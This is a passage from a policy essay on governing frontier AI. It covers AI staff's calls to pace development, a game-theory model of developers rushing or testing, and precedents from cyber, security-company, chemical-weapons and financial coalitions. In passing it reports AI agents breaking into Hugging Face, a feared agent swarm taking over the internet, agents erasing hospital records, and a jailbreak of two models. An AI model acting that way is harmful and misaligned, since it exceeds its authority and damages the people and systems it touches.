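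The best evidence of the pressure to rush, the last part of the premise, comes from people who work at the companies. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 28 July that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,200 people eventually signed it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

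The signatories say that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone can understand or control it. Society may need a way to get more time, but each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow frontier AI development, though they do not call for a pause.

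The signatories disagree about what those tools should be. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes they will not become excessive, The Decoder reports. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

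The 1,200 signatories are well placed to know whether competition is hurrying them, but they also have reasons to say that it is. A company that could be more careful can use competition as an excuse, and the companies now in the lead might benefit from a rule that slowed everyone down. The signatories also chose themselves, so they are not a fair sample of the workforce. Still, they include senior staff at four competing companies, and many were publicly describing a weakness in their own employer. Their testimony deserves considerable weight as evidence that the pressure exists, but less as a guide to what to do about it.

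In September several company heads also said that AI development should slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sorts the measures by who can take them. A company can give independent evaluators access without anyone's permission. Common safety standards and limits on the speed of development require cooperation from other companies in democratic countries, and some of that coordination also needs government support. Governments must negotiate agreements that include countries such as China. A company can act alone only on the first of these measures, which fits the third premise.

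Little has happened to make a general slowdown likely. ABC News lists competition, profit and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles, though OpenAI put off its stock-market listing while it continued its safety work. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, Martin also writes that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

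Amodei's June essay gives a different reason from the Paris signatories' for not leaving AI to either side. The signatories say that neither governments nor companies are able to manage AI alone. Amodei worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies" because either might gain too much power, and calls for checks on both. The essay mentions the East India Company as a firm that acquired some of the powers of a state. If the problem is inability, governments and companies should combine their strengths. But if the problem is too much power in one place, combining them could make it worse, and they should keep enough distance to restrain each other.

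### Two developers deciding whether to test

A small game shows how companies can end up careless even when they would all prefer to be careful. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each either test a new agent thoroughly before releasing it or rush it out. The numbers below are invented and represent everything a company cares about, including income, reputation and its own safety.

| | B tests | B rushes |
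|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 3, B gets 8 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 8, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B tests, A gets 6 by testing and 8 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by rushing. Rushing is better for A whatever B does, so game theorists call it A's dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both rush and get 4 each, although both would have got 6 if they had tested. Neither developer can fix this by testing alone, because its own payoff would fall from 4 to 3.

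Now suppose a company that rushes faces an expected penalty. If the other company tests, rushing is worth 8 minus the penalty and testing is worth 6, so testing is better when the penalty is above 2. If the other company rushes, rushing is worth 4 minus the penalty and testing is worth 3, so testing is better when the penalty is above 1. An expected penalty above 2 therefore makes testing better in both cases, and both companies test.

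A penalty of 1.5 is too small to make both companies test. A company does better by rushing if its competitor tests (6.5 against 6), but better by testing if its competitor rushes (3 against 2.5), so the stable result is that one tests and the other rushes. A regulator might cite the company that tests as proof that its policy is working, even though the other releases the dangerous agent.

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. This penalty has to be above 2, so if a regulator catches only a quarter of the companies that rush, the fine has to be above 8, which is more than a company earns by rushing alone. The fine has to be above 4 if the regulator catches half of them, and above 20 if it catches one in ten. Governments can therefore make up for modest fines with good inspection, but companies hold most of the information that good inspection requires.

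Companies might also restrain each other without a regulator if they expect to compete for a long time. Suppose each company tests until the other rushes, then rushes in every later round. A company that rushes first gains 2 in that round (8 instead of 6) but loses 2 in every round afterwards (4 instead of 6). Rushing therefore leaves it no better off if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. This restraint depends on each company being able to see whether the other has tested and believing that there will be many later rounds. A developer has little reason to worry about later retaliation if it expects AI to start improving itself next year and the winner to stay ahead permanently.

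The game is much simpler than reality, where there are more than two developers, they do not all have the same amount to gain, and testing is a matter of degree. The scores also leave out harm to everyone else, such as a hospital that a badly tested agent shuts down. Even so, the game shows that developers can face pressure to rush without having bad motives, and that persuading one company to behave better may not change the result.

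### Would liability, insurance or reputation be enough?

In the game, the cost of rushing need not come from a regulator. If lawsuits, insurance premiums or lost customers cost a company more than 2 when it rushes, it will test. Someone who thinks these pressures are strong enough could reject the third premise, or at least doubt that governments and companies need a special arrangement.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how reputation can drive a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices push others to copy them. Anthropic asks recruits who joined because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, according to Amodei, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. In the game, this reputational benefit would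 add to the score for testing, and an addition above 2 would make both companies test.

In the same essay, however, Amodei calls for laws on risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development. He has more faith in reputation than most people and a commercial reason to praise it, but still does not think it is enough. Reputation is also limited because recruits and customers can reward only the precautions they know about, and much of what matters happens inside the company before release.

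Under liability law, a court can award compensation for harm that no regulator foresaw. Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, argues that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm, as Karpf notes. But the victim first has to find out whose agent caused the damage, and the clinic with six false bookings may never do so. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so one worth $100 billion would lose the same amount whether it caused $100 billion of damage or $1 trillion. Amodei, writing after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Few companies could pay for that, and the rest would have no financial reason to prevent damage beyond what they could pay.

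Insurers could help with ordinary accidents by charging careless developers more, which would reward good testing every year without waiting for a disaster. To set prices, though, they need to know how each developer tests and have a record of past losses. No such record exists for a catastrophe that has never happened. Insurers also normally cap what they will pay, so $1 billion of cover would barely change a company's position if it faced a $300 billion loss.

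These pressures are useful against frequent, traceable, moderate harm, which is most of the harm agents have caused so far. They are weakest against the catastrophes that worry the Paris signatories most. They also depend on governments more than the objection implies, since courts must enforce liability. In a world that relied on liability, governments and companies would each do their own jobs without a coalition.

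### Two governments deciding whether to enforce

Someone has to impose the penalty in the game, and governments face a similar choice themselves. Suppose two countries both have laws that require testing, and each government decides whether to enforce its law. If both enforce, each gets 6. If only one does, developers and data centres move to the lax country, which gets 8, while the strict one gets 3. If neither enforces, each gets 4 and both have badly tested agents. These are the same scores as before, so each government does better by not enforcing, whatever the other does, and both end up with 4.

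This undermines the solution to the companies' game. A developer that can move to a lax country, or serve its customers from there, no longer expects a penalty above 2, so rushing becomes the better choice again. *Pacing the Frontier* makes the same point, that countries as well as companies are under pressure not to slow down alone.

No world authority can fine a government for failing to enforce its own law, so other governments have to impose the penalty. They could close their markets to agents from the lax country or cut off its supply of chips. A chip embargo would be unusually powerful because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But it would also be a drastic response to a missed safety test, and the lax government might not believe the threat.

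Cooperation between governments is easier if the reward for being lax is smaller than it seems. Amodei argues that a country gives up "relatively little strategic advantage" by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", ABC News reports. Suppose that being lax alone is worth 5 in the game instead of 8. Each government then prefers to enforce if it is confident that the other will, since 6 is better than 5, but still prefers to be lax if the other is lax, since 4 is better than 3. The governments no longer need to punish each other, but they need to be able to check what the other is doing. This is much easier to arrange, though still hard between the United States and China.

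Real governments also differ far more than the two in the game. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, so it could slow frontier AI development as a whole by enforcing a law at home, and its main worry would be China. If Norway stopped enforcing its law, hardly any frontier developers would be affected. A group of governments that left out the United States could still protect its own markets, but it could do little about the speed of development.

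### Cooperation or co-decision?

The argument so far gives governments good reasons to coordinate with one another and to get information from companies. Whether it also entitles companies to help make the rules is a separate question.

Aviation has the same division of strengths as AI. Airlines know more than any official about their own aircraft, crews and maintenance, while regulators have the authority to demand records, inspect planes and ground them. Neither could make flying safe without the other, but that does not mean airlines should have a vote on safety standards. The law requires them to give the regulator the information it needs, and they can still complain about the rules. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official quoted by ABC News, suggests judging AI companies the way we judge airlines, by whether they go a long time without a crash.

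Amodei has compared evaluators who have desks at AI companies to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it, and that they would achieve little without the threat of heavy fines. Karpf also thinks letting the industry shape its own regulation is a mistake, even if its leaders mean well.

The premises therefore support cooperation in which governments keep the final say but not, as they stand, co-decision. Amodei's proposal for the United States is closer to the aviation model than to co-decision. Qualified third parties would have to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Karpf suspects that such plans mainly impose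 on other companies what Anthropic already does. That is a fair reason to examine the details, but the government would still make the final decision.

The case for co-decision needs a further premise, and a plausible one is that AI changes much faster than aircraft do. A regulator may therefore not know what to ask for, since an official can demand a test's results only if she knows the test exists. Sensible rules may also become pointless within months, as Anthropic's experience with its own safety lists suggests, and the people who notice first usually work at the developer. These are reasons to consult companies often and to let an agency revise its rules quickly, but a regulator can do both without giving companies a vote. It can also consult academics, independent evaluators and former employees, who have less to lose from a strict rule.

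A more worrying possibility is that companies will tell governments less if the companies have no say. Staff who see the regulator as an opponent may answer only the exact question on the form, and lawyers may remove useful details from the answer. Fines for withholding information and protected channels for whistleblowers help, but they probably do not produce the early, informal warning that an engineer might give to an official she trusts. How much less frank companies would be is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between companies.

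The best argument for co-decision, at least for smaller countries, is that they have little leverage over developers abroad. When an airline flies to Amsterdam, Dutch inspectors can examine the plane. But a developer can serve Dutch customers from a data centre in Texas, and if the Dutch government acts alone, its only real threat is to shut the company out of a fairly small market. The government may therefore have to bargain, and a say in the rules is one of the few things it can offer. Countries that bargain as a group, as the Netherlands already does through the European Union, have less need to make this offer.

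The common framework in the Paris Declaration, which developers will help write, goes further than the declaration's premise can justify. Sierra Leone might reasonably let OpenAI help write the rules if that were the only way to see the company's test results, but the United States could demand those results by law.

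## What earlier coalitions of governments and companies achieved

Governments and companies worked together on other dangers before AI, and some of those arrangements are old enough to judge. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies open their plants to inspectors but have no vote on the rules. In the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), private security companies help make the rules that bind them (co-decision). The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace and the Christchurch Call on terrorist content online are less demanding, because governments and companies publish their promises and each signatory decides how to keep them.

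### The Paris Call and the Christchurch Call

The Paris Call of 2018 looks a lot like the Paris Declaration of 2026. Macron launched it at the first Paris Peace Forum. The text on the French Foreign Ministry's website lists nine aims, such as protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks and stopping companies from "hacking back" at their attackers. States, companies and other organisations can all sign. They have no vote, because the text creates no board or assembly, and a signatory that breaks its commitments faces no penalty. Unlike the 2026 declaration, the text states where supporters would meet the following year.

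The Paris Call succeeded in gathering signatories. At the launch, MIT Technology Review's *France has launched a global cyber arms pact* complained that the United States, Russia and China had not signed. Three years later the United States and the European Union joined, and the Paris Call's *For trust and security in cyberspace* (2021) counted 81 states, 706 companies and more than 400 other bodies. A government that does not sign at the start, like the United States in November 2026, may therefore still sign later, though it took a change of president for the United States to join the Paris Call.

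An effect on cyberattacks is much harder to find. The German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms*, a sympathetic policy brief produced with Microsoft in 2021, found that nobody monitored whether signatories kept to the principles and that there was no way to press them to do so. The fund proposed that the call's new working groups set measurable targets, such as yearly growth in the number of signatories or a set number of meetings with UN negotiators. These targets measure activity, so the call could have met them every year while attacks on hospitals kept rising.

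The Paris Call's most concrete result is the Pall Mall Process, which France and Britain started in 2024 and which deals only with commercial spyware and hacking services. One of the call's nine aims was to stop malicious hacking tools from spreading, and the French Foreign Ministry describes the process as building on the call. By July 2026, 27 countries had signed its code of practice for states, according to Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* On 11 November 2026, two days after the declaration on AI, 14 governments adopted guidelines for the companies that sell these tools and services. Under these, companies should vet their customers and halt sales when serious misuse is a credible risk, according to Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*. The guidelines carry no penalties, so any pressure has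 to come from governments that buy the tools or license their export.

Starks (2026) reports in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* that the United States backed the guidelines but that human rights groups think they fall short. Membership is another weakness because Israel and India, where some of the vendors have their headquarters, do not take part. The participating companies, such as Thales and NCC Group, also do not sell the services that cause the most concern, as The Record noted after an earlier meeting.

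On 15 March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand and streamed the attack live on Facebook. Two months later Macron and Jacinda Ardern, then New Zealand's prime minister, persuaded governments and companies to adopt a set of voluntary commitments called the Christchurch Call, according to *Christchurch Call* by New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT). Inquirer Technology's *What is the 'Christchurch Call' against online extremism?* lists Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter among the first backers. Membership later grew to more than 55 governments and 12 online services, according to MFAT's *Zoom and Roblox join the Christchurch Call*.

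Governments and companies made 25 commitments under the Christchurch Call. No inspector checks whether they keep them, and critics complain that large platforms can ignore them without being held accountable, as Tech Policy Press' *The Christchurch Call to Action Loses Its Government Funding* reports. In 2024 France and New Zealand moved the work to a foundation funded by pledges from supporters and donors. The same article welcomes this because companies that pay have more of a stake, and those that only want good publicity become easier to spot. But the sums are tiny for such companies, and a foundation that needs their money may hesitate to criticise them. Supporters also do not choose the foundation's board, though Tech Policy Press' *The Christchurch Call to Action Foundation Should Be Governed by Its Multistakeholder Community* argues that they should be able to nominate and elect it.

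Platforms have become faster at cutting off livestreams of attacks. Facebook learned of the Christchurch stream only after it had ended, and then removed 1.5 million copies in a day. When a gunman streamed a shooting in Buffalo, New York, in 2022, the streaming service Twitch says it cut him off within two minutes of the first shots, but a saved copy drew more than three million views on another site. Twitch's owner, Amazon, supports the Call, but it is unclear how much credit the Call deserves for the faster response. The big platforms had been sharing tools for finding terrorist material since 2017, and after Christchurch they had strong commercial reasons to improve them. In Scoop's *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron*, Luxon, then New Zealand's prime minister, credits the Call with having "curtailed violent extremism online", but this is weak evidence because New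 Zealand's government helped found the Call.

### Private security companies

Private security companies guard embassies, mines and ships, often with guns and in places where courts barely function. After a series of abuses in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Swiss government and the Red Cross brought together governments, companies and campaigners, who finished a code of conduct in 2010. It covers many topics, including the use of force, detention and the vetting of guards. By 2013, 708 companies had signed it.

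That year the participants set up the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) to oversee the code. Members had to pay dues and submit to checks. Five years later it had 92 member companies. Mergers and closures explain some of the gap between the number of signatories and the number of members, but many companies also seem to have been more willing to sign the code than to have their compliance checked.

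ICoCA's *Articles of Association* divides members into companies, governments and civil society organisations, each with four of the 12 board seats. A decision needs eight votes, including at least two from each group, so three of the four company directors can block any decision by voting against it or staying away. In April 2026 too few company directors attended a board meeting for the board to adopt any resolutions, according to ICoCA's (2026) minutes. Requiring support from each group also protects the public, since companies and governments cannot weaken the code without civil society's agreement. Any amendment needs two-thirds of the votes in each group.

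A company that wants a certificate first hires a commercial auditor to check its management against a recognised standard. ICoCA then reviews the audit, asks for further information on human rights and issues a certificate for three years. During that time, ICoCA staff follow news reports, read the company's self-assessment and sometimes visit. Anyone who says that a guard has harmed them can complain to ICoCA, which will point them to a grievance procedure, often the company's own. ICoCA can recommend that the company put things right, but it cannot award compensation. If the company refuses to act, ICoCA's board can suspend or expel it.

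The most thorough outside test of these certificates, *Certifying Private Security Companies* (MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt, 2019), found serious failings. From February to September 2018, it monitored the websites of all 16 companies that ICoCA had then certified for work on land, looking for things that the standards require companies to publish, such as a human rights policy and a way for outsiders to complain. No company had everything, and one had nothing. Two offered no complaints procedure that an outsider could find, and five had procedures aimed mainly at their own employees, which are of little use to a villager beaten by a guard. Some companies had got worse since their first audit. ICoCA had not suspended anyone for breaking the code.

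MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt attribute much of this to the auditors, who are paid by the companies they audit. Auditors have few customers, and one who fails a client may lose its business. Governments and companies had also discouraged ICoCA from checking the auditors' work, arguing that this would duplicate it. MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt did find that companies' understanding of human rights had improved somewhat. However, their study measured only what companies publish, and a company with a poor website may still have disciplined guards. They had also helped draft the code and the standards, so they knew the system well but had been involved in its politics.

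ICoCA has grown a lot since. In its annual report, ICoCA (2025) counted 177 companies, 85 of them certified, along with 60 civil society organisations and eight governments. By April 2026 it had 189 companies and ten governments. Its staff told the board that it has grown mainly because customers ask for membership when they invite bids. In Iraq and Somalia customers increasingly require a certificate, some Swiss embassies require one in their contracts, and every security company on an oil pipeline from Uganda has to be a member. ICoCA's *Certification* page makes the stronger claim that clients "across all sectors" now require certification. The board minutes are probably more reliable, because they also mention companies that stay at a lower level of membership for lack of demand.

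None of these figures shows whether guards hurt fewer people. ICoCA received nine complaints against security companies in 2025, which is very few for an industry that works in about a hundred countries. The guards may be behaving well, or their victims may never have heard of ICoCA. It is also unclear how often ICoCA punishes companies. The annual report lists seven active concerns about compliance and no terminations of membership, but a quarterly update from ICoCA (2025) lists two terminations between July and September. Both could be right if the annual report counts only expulsions for breaking the code.

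One case shows how far ICoCA's checks can go. In April 2024 UN human rights experts wrote about alleged abuses at the North Mara gold mine in Tanzania, where a certified company provides security. That December, ICoCA staff visited and interviewed guards, managers, police and local people. They found no credible evidence against the company. But they had no remit to investigate the public police who also work around the mine, so any abuses by police fell outside the review. They gave their detailed report to the company and the mine's owner.

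### Chemical companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its 193 members are all states. Chemical companies advised the negotiators and let governments rehearse inspections in working plants, but had no seat or vote. Airlines have a similar role in aviation regulation.

The treaty applies to companies through national law. Each state must make its companies declare certain chemicals and plants, and let in inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In Britain, for example, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero handles the declarations, inspections and licences and reports to Parliament every year, most recently in its *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. A company that hides something can be prosecuted in its own country,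 and a state that does so can lose its rights within the OPCW, including its vote, as Syria did in 2021.

The OPCW normally plans 241 industry inspections a year. It cut this to 200 in 2024 and 2025, with 130 planned for plants that make no listed chemical but have equipment that could be adapted to make one. Several thousand sites are open to inspection, so most go uninspected in a given year. Inspections are meant to make cheating risky, which doesn't require catching every cheat.

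Membership also protects trade. Since 2000, the treaty has barred members from trading some of the listed chemicals with countries outside it, and American chemical companies lobbied the Senate to ratify it partly because they feared losing customers abroad. Article XI gives poorer countries a further reason to join by promising cooperation in the peaceful use of chemistry, whereas the Paris Declaration offers Sierra Leone no similar benefit. Governments review how well they are keeping the Article XI promise, using documents such as the OPCW's *Progress Made and Review of the Status of Implementation of Article XI* (2025).

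The treaty has the clearest effect of the four arrangements. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. However, these weapons belonged to governments, so governments deserve most of the credit. Nobody can measure how much nerve gas the inspections of industry kept factories from making.

The system also depends on what states choose to reveal. Syria joined in 2013 and declared its weapons programme, and inspectors spent the next decade asking about gaps in the declaration. They got much better access only after the Syrian government fell in December 2024. OPCW (2026) reported that they had since visited 20 locations, at least two of which may be places that Syria should have declared. The OPCW's head reminded governments in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) that the staff cannot start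 an investigation and that only member states can take decisive action. Some members are also slow to report on their national laws. When the OPCW asked in 2025 how far they had got with these laws, 136 replied, which OPCW (2025) called the second-highest number ever.

### What the stronger bodies had in common

| | Does anyone verify what members do? | Do outsiders sit on the board? | Does membership bring something valuable? |
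|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | No | There is no board | Mainly reputation |
| Christchurch Call | No formal checks | The foundation has a board, but supporters do not elect it | Mainly reputation and contacts |
| ICoCA | Yes, through auditors whom companies pay, plus ICoCA's own monitoring | Yes, civil society has four of 12 seats | Yes, contracts |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, through international inspectors | No, only governments | Yes, trade in listed chemicals |

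The two bodies that verify their members are also the two in which membership is worth money, and these facts are probably connected. Security companies accept audits because embassies will not hire them otherwise, and chemical companies accept inspectors more readily when the treaty keeps their export markets open. But four cases that differ in so many other ways cannot show that the financial benefit is what makes verification possible. Verification may also be what makes membership valuable, because customers have little reason to ask for a certificate until somebody has checked what it certifies.

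Who employs the inspectors seems to matter more than whether outsiders sit on the board. The OPCW's governing council has no outsiders, but its inspectors are not paid by the chemical plants they inspect. ICoCA gave campaigners a third of its board, yet it still certified private security companies that did not meet its standards, because it accepted auditors' findings without checking them. An AI coalition that copied both ICoCA's board and its auditing would probably also certify companies that did not meet its standards.

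### How AI agents differ

ICoCA's influence depends on customers having a choice. An embassy in Baghdad that requires a certificate can pick from many companies, so one that refuses to be audited loses the work to a competitor. Most widely used agents, however, run on models from three developers. A government that turned all three away would have to use a weaker model, and the developers know this. But a few well-trained inspectors could watch three developers far more closely than ICoCA can watch 189 companies. They would have to work faster, because a frontier developer may replace its main model several times in three years. A certificate lasting that long makes some sense for a company that guards the same mine throughout.

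The small number of companies that train frontier models also makes the Paris Call a poor guide. Its 706 companies were useful because internet security depends on a huge number of organisations looking after their own systems. Signatures from companies that train no frontier models, however many, would not make up for Google's absence from an agreement on frontier AI.

The Christchurch Call deals with material that computers can recognise. Once a platform has identified a terrorist video, it can make a digital fingerprint of the file, which it and other platforms can use to block matching uploads. An agent breaking into a hospital's network has no such fingerprint, and its commands may look just like those of an agent that the hospital's engineers have asked to find flaws. Removing a video a day late also still protects people who would have seen it afterwards, but if an agent has erased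 patient records, stopping it a day late does not restore them.

The main difference between chemicals and AI models is physical. An inspector who finds ten tonnes of an ingredient for nerve gas can weigh it, seal the tank and come back later to check whether any is missing. A model is a file, so a thief can copy it and leave the original unchanged. Once a developer has released an open-weight model, no inspection can establish how many copies exist. The specialised chips that train and run frontier models are more like chemicals, because they are expensive, countable and hard to make. Inspectors could therefore track large data centres even if they could not track models.

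Frontier AI developers also have much more to lose from strict rules than chemical companies did in the 1990s, and more reason to want a vote on them. Almost no chemical company relied on nerve gas for revenue, so the ban required little of the industry beyond paperwork and occasional inspections. But an AI agent's skill at finding flaws in software helps developers sell it, even though the same skill is dangerous.

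### Do such bodies produce only declarations?

Sceptics can find support in all four cases. More than a thousand organisations joined the Paris Call, and nobody checked what they did next. Alexandra Paulus, a security researcher at a German institute, told Panagiotopoulos that without a way to hold states to account, the Pall Mall code for states "becomes a mere declaration of intent". Sceptics also worry that weak promises can be worse than none. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, thinks the Pall Mall Process makes spyware seem normal by setting out how to use it responsibly. Others fear that a disreputable vendor could join to improve its reputation, but diplomats reply that companies under sanctions cannot take part. AI developers could get a similar benefit from appearing with presidents in Paris, particularly if legislators conclude that somebody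 is already dealing with the problem.

Defenders can answer that declarations sometimes grow into firmer commitments. Paulus herself says that drafting the Pall Mall code started new debates inside governments, and she approves of its focus on one narrow problem with a small group of like-minded countries. ICoCA began as a code that companies merely signed, and it now has auditors, a complaints procedure and several times as many certified companies as in 2018. Few governments would have agreed to all that at the first meeting, and the founders might have got nothing if they had insisted on it.

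That answer is persuasive about ICoCA, where customers gave companies a reason to accept checks, but less so about the Paris Call. Eight years passed between the call and the Pall Mall guidelines for companies, which still carry no penalties. Waiting is also riskier with AI agents than with security guards if agents improve even roughly as fast as their developers expect.

The Paris Declaration of 2026 is currently more like the Paris Call than ICoCA, but its signatories could change that without amending the text. The Dutch government could, for instance, buy agents only from developers that have shown an independent evaluator that they can shut their agents down. One medium-sized customer might not be enough to persuade OpenAI to do this, but nine governments with the same condition in their contracts would be harder to ignore. Google would also have to meet the condition if it wanted their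 business.

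## Which countries and companies should belong

On 17 June 2026, the last day of the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, the heads of about a dozen AI companies had lunch with the leaders of seven rich democracies and several guest countries. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, counts only one earlier G7 summit at which leaders held a formal session with business people, when they met internet executives in Deauville in 2011.

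On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a reported jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Anthropic shut both models down worldwide to comply. The other governments in the talks had therefore just learned that the US could cut off their access without notice.

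### What the company heads proposed

Amodei and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, both wanted the United States to lead. Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). He proposed that they cooperate on access to frontier models, the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and a chip trade that would exclude China. Hassabis asked for an American-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies.

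Altman called for "an international forum for discussion" that would set globally accepted standards for testing and analyse risks impartially. *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders* describes a sharp split between Amodei, who wanted to "isolate common adversaries", and Altman, who wanted everyone on Earth to benefit. They may have been closer on membership. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters the forum would be for "the different democratic countries" and led by the United States. He added that common standards could help countries keep their access to frontier models, which must have appealed to governments that had just lost access to two of them.

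Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reports that Macron promised a platform on which a few democracies would define standards. Arthur Mensch of Mistral was warier, and told Politico that American companies could become "unassailable" abroad by owning and enforcing the standards. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that the leaders also discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies.

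Nobody made a binding commitment at the lunch. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) finds that the other G7 members want to cooperate with the United States but also depend on it less, and are spending heavily to reduce that dependence.

### The Financial Stability Board as a model

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), according to an OpenAI official quoted in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Hemmadi (2026) also attributes this account to OpenAI, so Carney's exact meaning is uncertain. But he knows the FSB well, having chaired it from 2011 to 2018.

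G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in response to the 2008 financial crisis. According to FSB (2026), it brings together the authorities responsible for financial stability in 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international financial institutions and groups of regulators. It consults about 70 other jurisdictions through six regional groups and has a secretariat in Basel.

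Members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) look for weaknesses in the financial system, agree on how to deal with them, carry out the decisions at home and check each other's progress. The agenda for their June 2026 meeting in London included current vulnerabilities, good practice for banks that use AI, and whether members had done what they agreed to do, according to FSB (2026). The board can issue warnings, but it can't fine a bank or overrule a government. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers about the cyber risks of frontier AI and asked authorities to support safe release of the models, according to FSB (2026).

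Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that AI standards need enforcement comparable to that of international financial standards, because voluntary standards are only suggestions. It points out that national regulators enforce the international rules on how much capital banks must hold. A country that ignores the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, risks a blacklisting that damages its standing in financial markets.

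The Financial Stability Board is a weaker precedent for the Évian proposals than it first seems. Its members include China but no commercial banks, so a true copy would give Chinese officials a seat and would consult Altman and Amodei without giving them a vote. The board could also rely on bank regulators that had existed for decades, whereas most countries have no authority with the power to inspect a frontier model.

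### Coalitions that share chips

Amodei's June essay describes the coalition of democracies in more detail. Members would share chips and the equipment for making them, and keep both from adversaries. They would align their safety rules, exchange intelligence about terrorists who try to use AI to build biological weapons, and help defend each other against hostile AI. They would also spread the benefits, for example by harmonising their approval of new drugs. Only states would belong, and each would keep full authority over its own affairs.

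The coalition would start with democracies and then admit less natural allies that were willing to meet its standards. Amodei would like the whole world to join eventually, and wants to steadily increase both the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of staying outside. One condition is that members reject AI-powered repression. Bahrain, which signed in Paris, might struggle to meet it, and Amodei does not say who would decide whether a country had. Members might be tempted to apply the condition less strictly to a country with plenty of money and electricity for data centres.

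Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also uses chips as the reward for joining, but countries would earn them by accepting inspection. The design has four institutions:

1. **National regulation.** A company would notify its government before training a very large model, prove that its security was good enough, open its data centres to audits, and let independent evaluators test the model before release.
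2. **An International AI Agency.** The agency would harmonise these national rules, monitor whether companies and countries followed them, and help members to use AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a similar double task for nuclear energy.
3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material in much the same way.
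4. **A joint project.** The United States, its allies and companies would train the largest models together at highly secure sites.

Chips suit this purpose because they go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot stockpile enough of them to ignore the agreement for long. The most advanced AI chips are less than 1% of all high-end chips, and Belfield would exempt the rest. Many steps in making the advanced chips depend on one to three companies, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each kind of nuclear equipment under export control.

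Critics of the nuclear analogy argue that governments agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957 but do not agree about AI, that software is harder to control than uranium, and that the IAEA has failed anyway. Belfield replies that testing will produce the missing evidence about risk, that training a frontier model requires huge, visible data centres, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. The point about data centres is convincing for controlling training, but not for controlling the finished model, which a thief can copy. It also depends on better AI continuing to need far more computing power, and Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if methods needing less caught up.

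Belfield would prefer an agency that included every country developing frontier AI, since that would stop them from undercutting each other on safety. But rivalry, espionage and China's anger about existing export controls make an agency of American allies more likely. Even then, China would have a way to earn access to chips.

### A coalition of middle-sized economies

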